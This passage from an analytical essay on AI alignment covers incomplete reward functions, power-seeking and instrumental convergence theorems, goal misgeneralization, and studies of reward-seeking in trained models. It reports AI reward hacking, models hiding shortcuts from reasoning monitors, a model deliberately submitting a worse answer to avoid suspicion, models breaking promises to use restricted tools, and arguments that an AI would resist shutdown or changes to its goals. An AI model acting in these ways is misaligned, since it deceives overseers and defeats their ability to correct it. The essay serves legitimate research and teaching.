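Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a system whose reward function includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the system can improve one attribute only at the expense of another. They identify the exact conditions under which indefinitely optimizing any such incomplete reward will eventually push the person's utility below any given level.

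A dam can illustrate this. Suppose a system divides 100 units of water between farms and the river below. It starts by giving 20 units to each and leaving 60 in the reservoir. People care about both uses, and their utility is

u = ln(water for farms) + ln(water for the river)

Because of the logarithms, doubling either amount always adds the same utility, and utility falls without limit as either amount approaches zero. The designers reward the system only for water that reaches the farms.

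| Stage | Farms | River | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 5.99 |
| The system uses the stored water | 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| It takes most of the river's share | 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| It takes nearly all of the river's share | 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At first the incomplete reward helps, because the system can give the farms more water without taking any from the river. Designers who tested a weak system that never got past this stage would conclude that their reward function worked. A stronger system with the same reward function would then do more harm.

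The unlimited loss depends on three assumptions. First, utility must be able to fall without limit. If a dry river were only finitely bad, utility would stop falling once the river was dry. Second, the omitted attribute must compete with the rewarded one. A reward for slower driving that leaves out noise would probably reduce noise anyway. Third, the system must keep optimizing, whereas many real systems stop when they run out of time or money. The result is therefore a warning about powerful optimization of objectives with important omissions, and it doesn't imply that every incomplete objective ends in disaster.

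Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to let the reward function refer to the whole state of the world, for example by penalizing any change to things the designers have not mentioned. The dam would then stop at 80 units for the farms and 20 for the river, with a utility of 7.38, not far below the 7.82 it would get from giving each 50. But this requires measuring everything the designers did not mention, and a system that must leave those things alone cannot improve them. Knox and colleagues add that such penalties can have the same problems as reward shaping.

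The other remedy is to let people change the reward function as they see the results. Somebody who noticed the river falling could add its water level to the objective. This resembles Dewey's view that people revise their ends in light of the means. The remedy requires only that people recognize an omission when it starts to cause harm. It fails if the damage is invisible or permanent, or if the system works faster than people can check.

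*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who write contracts. Both have to turn their goals into terms that can be carried out, and both can leave things out. A contract to deliver furniture need not mention the customer's vase, because the movers know not to break it and a court would make them pay if they did. A simple reinforcement learning system has only its reward function to guide it. A modern language model was trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so it may well have learned that the vase should not be broken, but this does not ensure that training will make it act accordingly.

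### Penalizing what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for shortcuts. For example, a model that has to write a working program may make the tests end early so that the program appears to pass. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor in 2025 OpenAI research that saw only a model's actions caught 60 percent of cases of one such trick, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95 percent.

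When the OpenAI researchers penalized a model during training for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model took fewer shortcuts but no longer mentioned the ones it still took. They urged developers not to put strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning.

Google reported a similar result in October 2026, in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. In a small training run, separate from any model the company released, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

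If the signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start, and the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the training only by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the model was getting worse.

The developers wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but they penalized it for writing about shortcuts, which was only a sign of taking them. The heart drugs also targeted only a sign, if irregular heartbeats were mainly a sign of a damaged heart. A model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. The second may be easier to learn, because a shortcut that works still earns the reward for solving the task.

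The OpenAI researchers penalized the reasoning deliberately, while Google found the effect in an existing run, which is weaker evidence. But in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

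A model's written reasoning is incomplete even when nobody penalizes it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes experiments that added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Developers can still learn a lot from the reasoning if they use it to estimate how often a model takes shortcuts and don't use it to calculate the reward. Similarly, an analyst should use emissions figures to forecast illness but not score options on the emissions themselves.

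### Would Keeney's procedure help?

Several of the faults that Knox and colleagues look for in reward functions have counterparts in Keeney's method.

| Fault in a driving reward function | Corresponding step in Keeney's method |
|---|---|
| A reward for staying in the center of the lane | Ask why this matters, and leave it out if it is only a means |
| No term for passengers' comfort | Have passengers and other people affected list their objectives |
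| Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs, which both include damage to the car | Divide the consequences so that each counts once |
| A crash penalty set by trial and error | Ask how much extra travel time or cost people would accept to avoid a given risk |

The third fault requires some care, because the collision penalty also covers injuries to people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues recommend splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other property and repairs, then counting repairs only once. American Express separated profit from market share in much the same way.

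Knox and colleagues suggest setting the weights by expressing every consequence in money. Government agencies already do this for small risks of death, and in 2020 the U.S. Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.6 million per life. A reward function that used such a figure would be unlikely to favor crashing over staying parked. Any weight for crashes implies a price on a life, though people may object to setting one, and the low penalties in the published papers implied very low prices.

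Keeney's network of means could also help designers set potentials, because it shows which intermediate steps are likely to lead to the end. For a delivery robot, the potential might rise when it picks up a parcel and rise again when it reaches the right street. If an arrow in the network is wrong, training may take longer but the best behavior stays the same, which makes this method much safer than giving each step its own reward.

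*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) comes close to applying the whole procedure. The designer lists the task's objectives as exhaustively as possible from a written description, then asks repeated questions about them to find more fundamental objectives, until these satisfactorily cover the original list. Next, the designer finds measurable outcomes that stand in for the fundamental objectives and chooses a smaller set that is easy to measure and still represents the causes involved.

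The last step is to work out weights from people's preferences, which gives a range of acceptable weights rather than a single set. If passengers would accept a two-minute delay to avoid one hard stop but would refuse a five-minute delay, avoiding a hard stop is worth between two and five minutes of delay. Further answers can narrow the range.

The framework shows how designers could apply Keeney's steps to a reward function. To test whether the steps lead to better systems, researchers could give two groups of designers the same task, have only one group follow the steps, and have people judge the resulting systems without knowing which group designed them. Siebert and Keeney made similar comparisons in experiments with students, but they measured how many alternatives the students thought of, whereas a reinforcement learning system finds its own.

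That difference also makes measurement harder. The framework relies on proxy attributes, and Knox and colleagues ran into problems with all three that they tried to write for driving. For progress, they considered the share of the route completed. This measure gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passengers exactly halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the other half before they start, though most people would much prefer the second. For obeying the law, they could not find a natural way to combine fines with time in court or in prison. For passengers' experience, they considered surveys, which are biased and would annoy passengers if given after every trip.

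A government comparing five flood plans can use rough attributes because people can reject the best-scoring plan if it is absurd. An AI system in training may try millions of behaviors, and it will tend to find any that score well for the wrong reasons. For some ends, such as giving a user honest and useful advice, nobody has an automatic measure that would remain reliable under such a search. Designers who followed Keeney's procedure would identify honest advice as the end and users' ratings as only a proxy for it, but they would still need a measure to put in the reward function.

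Even a perfect reward function may not be enough, because a system can learn an objective that differs from the written one. Suppose designers train the vacuum cleaner with a point for every clean square, and every floor in training is white. The robot may learn to scrub away dark spots, which earns every available point on a white floor. In a house with a patterned rug, it might then keep scrubbing at the pattern. The designers specified the right objective, so asking them again why they wanted a clean floor would not reveal the mistake. They would have to test the robot on other floors or find out what it had learned. A more capable system could learn to pursue the reward itself, and it might then do well in every test its designers thought of.

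## Instrumental subgoals in arguments about AI risk

Designers who don't know which objective a system has learned may still be able to predict some of what it will do. A system that aims to prove theorems and one that aims to win at chess would both do better with more computers, and neither can achieve anything after somebody switches it off. Some researchers conclude that capable AI systems with very different goals would adopt many of the same subgoals, a claim they call instrumental convergence.

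### A few means to almost every end

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special care. It would resist being turned off, because it could not win games while off, and it would gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists five means that he expects to be useful for a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The table applies three of these means to three illustrative goals.

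| Goal | More resources | Staying in operation | Keeping the goal unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Extra computers can search for a proof | A system that is off cannot search | A system retrained to write poetry would drop the theorem |
| Win at chess | Extra computers can look further ahead | A system that is off forfeits the game | A system retrained to let beginners win would lose |
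| Protect a forest | Money can buy the land | A system that is off cannot spot a fire | A system retrained to sell timber would cut down the trees |

In a means-ends network, each of the three means would have an arrow to each of the three goals. Unlike Keeney's procedure, Bostrom's argument does not require knowing the end. Someone who did not know which of these goals a system has could still expect it to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

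Not every goal gives a system all the usual instrumental subgoals. A system whose only goal is to be off by noon has no reason to keep running after noon. Bostrom describes cases in which an agent may have reason to change its goals. For example, if others can inspect its goals, it may adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that they will agree to work with it.

### Whose ends the means harm

Suppose a system's only objective is to prove a theorem within a month. It has an 80 percent chance of succeeding on its company's servers and an 82 percent chance if it also takes over the servers of a nearby hospital, so the second plan is better by the system's objective.

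An analyst who applied Keeney's questions to this reasoning would find no mistake. The system pursues the servers only because they would help it prove the theorem, and it would have no use for them once it had a proof. The division manager, by contrast, mistook cheaper production for an end and overlooked the other ways his choice affected profit. The system can account for every effect its choice has on proving the theorem and still choose the hospital's servers.

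The patients bear the loss here, because keeping the hospital running is one of their fundamental objectives. That objective would rule out the plan if the system shared it. Asking what the servers are for cannot reveal the patients' objective, because the answer leads only to the system's own ends. Keeney's method could help earlier, when the designers decide whose objectives to list. They have left out the hospital, just as the river was left out in the dam example, and they may not notice as long as the system cannot reach the hospital's servers.

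### From useful to pursued

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom claims that certain means would raise the chance of achieving many different goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), calls these claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit and argues that the first does not establish the second. Agents have several goals and are not always willing to pursue one at the expense of all the others. For example, very few households rob banks, even though extra money would help almost any household with almost any plan.

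How much this objection helps depends on the weights. Suppose the system also cares about the hospital, which scores 1 if it keeps running and 0 if it does not, and gives this objective a weight of w. The theorem gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. If the hospital's servers raise the chance of a proof by an amount g, and taking them shuts the hospital down, the system will take them only if

(1 − w) × g > w

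When g is 0.02, as in the example, any weight above about 2 percent protects the hospital. If the servers would raise the chance of a proof from 10 to 90 percent, g is 0.8 and the weight has to be above 44 percent.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They suggest that AI systems, too, might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. That is reassuring if the system cares about people's welfare and would gain little by ignoring it. Thorstad is right that anyone predicting a catastrophe has to argue that systems will care too little about people to hold back. But anyone predicting that systems will care enough also has to support that claim, with evidence about what training makes systems care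 about.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which appeared at a conference in 2021. They model an agent's environment as a finite Markov decision process, which has a limited number of states and actions. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward, with later rewards counting for less.

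A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can go left, where it is switched off for good, or right, into a hall with three rooms. It stays forever in whichever room it enters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to being off and to the three rooms. In 18 of them, one of the rooms has the highest reward, so the optimal policy is to go right.

The result does not depend on those four numbers. If a reward function makes being off the best outcome, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a room makes going right optimal. Turner and colleagues showed more generally that if the options that follow one action include a rearranged copy of the options that follow another, the first action is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. So in many environments, optimal policies tend to keep the agent alive and its options open.

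"Tend" here refers to a share of possible reward functions. The theorem does not imply that three quarters of the systems people build would go right, because designers do not choose reward functions by shuffling numbers. It also assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy, and the example depends on the off state being permanent. If the agent could freely walk back out, going left would not reduce its options.

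Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by the reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They prove that optimal agents do not always choose the most powerful state. In one of their examples, an action that leads to a state with a power of 3/4 is optimal less often than an action that leads to a state with a power of 2/3.

A traveler's choice between a train station that serves three towns and a ferry that serves two islands shows how this can happen. If the value of each destination is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of the three towns is worth 3/4 on average, and the better of the two islands is worth 2/3. But the traveler can reach two of the towns sooner on foot, so the station is the best choice only when the third town is the best of the five destinations. This happens one time in five, while the ferry is the best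 choice two times in five.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem to agents that are not optimal. Suppose the agent in the hall picks at random between the two outcomes with rewards of 3 and 4. Averaged over the 24 orders, it still goes right three quarters of the time. The result holds because changing the agent's goal changes where it ends up, and more of the possible outcomes lie to the right.

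Turner applies the result to trained systems in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". This condition is significant because a trained system may have learned something else. The theorem would then apply only if whatever the system learned was also as likely to favor one outcome as another.

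### What random goals favor

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) presents five challenges to the leading theorems. A more basic question is how much of Bostrom's list would follow even if goals were random.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to show that agents with random desires tend to favor choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires, or give them more choices later. The first tendency is the least obvious. Suppose an agent has three options, one with a certain outcome and two with four equally likely outcomes each. If its desire for every outcome is an independent draw from the same bell curve, the certain option is the best about 40 percent of the time and each of the others about 30 percent. Averaging over four outcomes makes an option's overall value less extreme, so the certain option is more often the best and also more often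 the worst.

Gallow finds no such tendency toward the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the three tendencies he does find only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. A preference of 40 percent over 30 is a poor basis for predicting what one particular system will do. But an agent that makes many successive choices may gain much more from keeping its options open than one that chooses once, since an early loss can close off everything that would have come later.

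Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between Bostrom and the skeptics. He concludes that there is some truth in calling power a convergent goal, but that this may not help much with prediction, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. A million dollars is more useful than a chemistry laboratory for protecting a forest, but may be less useful for finding a drug. The ranking becomes clearer for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would let it achieve almost any goal. The argument is therefore more useful for predicting the behavior of systems far more powerful than everyone else than for predicting today's ordinary choices between useful resources.

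In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a difficulty about the arrows: the argument depends on an account of what it means to promote a goal. One natural account is that a means promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but whether it does depends on the alternative it is compared with. Taking the hospital's servers makes a proof more likely than doing nothing would, but it may make one less likely than thinking of a better method would, if the theft uses up time and leads the company to shut the system down. An arrow in Keeney's network has the same limitation, which is why he compares whole alternatives before choosing.

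### Would an agent protect its goals?

Gallow's second tendency supports Omohundro and Bostrom's claim that agents will tend to keep their goals unchanged. The usual argument is that an agent evaluates a change to its goals by its current goals. A system whose goal is to protect a forest can foresee that accepting an update that gives it the goal of selling timber would lead to fewer trees, so it has a reason to refuse.

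Southan, Ward and Semler reject this reasoning in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. A system that has given up on the forest no longer has that goal, so letting the trees fall is not a failure to take the means to any goal it has. They conclude that giving up a goal is not a failure of instrumental rationality.

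The argument works well for goals that simply fade. It is less convincing for the update, because the system has to accept it while its goal is still to protect the forest. A system that compares its actions by how many trees will survive should rank accepting the update low. Real systems may not compare actions this way. A system that only reacts to the task in front of it may never consider what a future version of itself would do.

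### Means that become ends

So far the agent has kept its means and ends separate. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill describes how people can stop doing so. He writes that money is worth only what it will buy, yet many people come to want it for itself and care more about having it than spending it. Mill says the same of power and fame. They help people achieve so many other things that people come to associate them with everything they want, and then want them as ends.

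On this account, the means most likely to become ends are those that serve the most ends, and these are the means on Bostrom's list. Mill does not consider the miser confused, either, because money has become part of the miser's happiness, as putting is part of golf. Unlike the miser, the students who worked longer for points presumably had no wish to own points and would have been glad to be told that they preferred vanilla.

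Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a useful way to tell the cases apart in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, which makes it a final value in Korsgaard's sense and a stricter idea than Keeney's fundamental objective. An instrumental value is an expected utility that the agent calculates from its terminal values and beliefs. In his example, someone pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, then hears that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there and puts the keys back on the table. The person wants chocolate as much as before, and only the probability of getting it by driving there has changed. If the person still wanted the keys after the news, the keys would have some other value to them.

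Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test on a trained system in 2022. They rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the system still jumped competently over the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. The reward function was correct, as it was for the robot that scrubbed at the patterned rug.

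Mill's miser once wanted what money could buy, but nothing suggests that getting the coin was ever this system's goal. Running right was a means in the designers' network of objectives, and training made it the system's goal without its first being a means for the system. A designer looking for such failures therefore cannot rely on seeing a system switch from one goal to another.

### Siding with the grader

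Reward is another means that a system might come to treat as an end. Developers reward a language model so that it will do good work, often using a grader, an automated process that scores the model's answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use "reward-seeking" for a model's tendency to base its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. They measured this tendency at several points in a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

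*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a simple case. When a user asked a model from late in the training run for a random odd number, and a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4.

Such cases are striking but measure the tendency poorly. A model that pursues reward and one that does what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. If researchers write in the prompt that the grader rewards something else, a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

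Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of made-up documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another, and in the other copy's documents the preferences were reversed. For a style f, the measure is

gap = (how often the model uses f when the grader prefers f) − (how often it uses f when the leadership prefers f)

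A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The two parties had to want different things because models otherwise guess that everyone wants the same thing. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a European law requiring a certain style and concluded that the leadership wanted that style too.

To check the measure, the researchers trained three models: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each model was trained to please. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's gap in favor of the grader trended upward over the training run. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so o3 was not just becoming more obedient to everyone.

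The choice of code style is harmless, so the researchers also used documents about honesty. In this test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Point in training | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
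|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

After training, the model broke 9 percent of its promises instead of 24, but its honesty had come to depend much more on what it thought would be rewarded. The column for honesty alone would therefore give a misleading impression that training had made the model more trustworthy. The differences are more informative than the individual rates, because all the documents discussed honesty and may have made the model more honest in general.

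These results come from one training run, before any safety training, and mostly from programming. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and the two models' training surely differed in many ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

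It is also unclear whether o3 treated the grader's approval as an end. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding changes to its goals, and their measure counts both as reward-seeking. The first case would resemble Mill's miser, or the system that ran past the coin. The second would be an instrumental subgoal of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

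Even when a behavior is plainly a means, its end can be uncertain. The researchers cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Avoiding suspicion was a means, but the end might have been to protect the model's score or the model itself.

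Yudkowsky's earthquake example suggests an experiment in which researchers give two copies of a model the same belief about what the grader prefers, but different beliefs about what happens to the score. One copy would believe that the score determines how developers train the model next, and the other that developers delete the score unread. A model that wants approval for its own sake should side with the grader in both cases, while a model that wants approval only to avoid being changed should do so only when it believes the score affects training. A model that sides with the grader in both cases might also be acting out of habit, so the test could more easily rule out the instrumental explanation than prove that the model wants approval for its own sake.

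### Why varied training might favor general strategies

Mill thought that people come to want money, power and fame for their own sake because these help them get many other things. Training may favor generally useful means for a similar reason, even if an AI system never reasons about its ends.

Suppose a model can learn a separate habit for each kind of task, such as a standard way of laying out an answer, or one general strategy of working out what the grader wants. At the start, the strategy is a thousand times weaker than any of the habits. Each round of training doubles the strength of whatever earns a reward in that round. After 20 rounds on the same kind of task, the habit for that task and the strategy have both doubled 20 times, so the strategy is still a thousand times weaker. But if the 20 rounds are split evenly across ten kinds of task, each habit doubles only twice, while the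 strategy still doubles 20 times and ends up about 260 times stronger than any of the habits.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to take over, and the boundary where this happens is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published a more general framework for explaining why some traits become more common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces the framework as a way to quantify arguments that researchers have mostly made in words, and reports tests on real training runs. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across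 environments, such as seeking reward.

This argument has the same structure as the table of goals at the start, with one means leading to many ends. But here training does the selecting, so the argument does not need an agent that plans ahead or has a fixed goal to protect. It also concerns one particular means. The o3 results do not show a model gathering resources or resisting being switched off, and a model could give great weight to its grader without doing either.

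Like seeking reward, working out what the user wants and doing it well earns rewards on many kinds of task, so varied training should strengthen it too. The two strategies earn the same reward whenever the grader is right. When the grader makes a mistake, for example by passing a program that only appears to work, reward-seeking earns more. In the doubling example, variety helps both strategies equally against the habits, so which of the two ends up stronger depends on how strong each was at the start and how often the grader is wrong.
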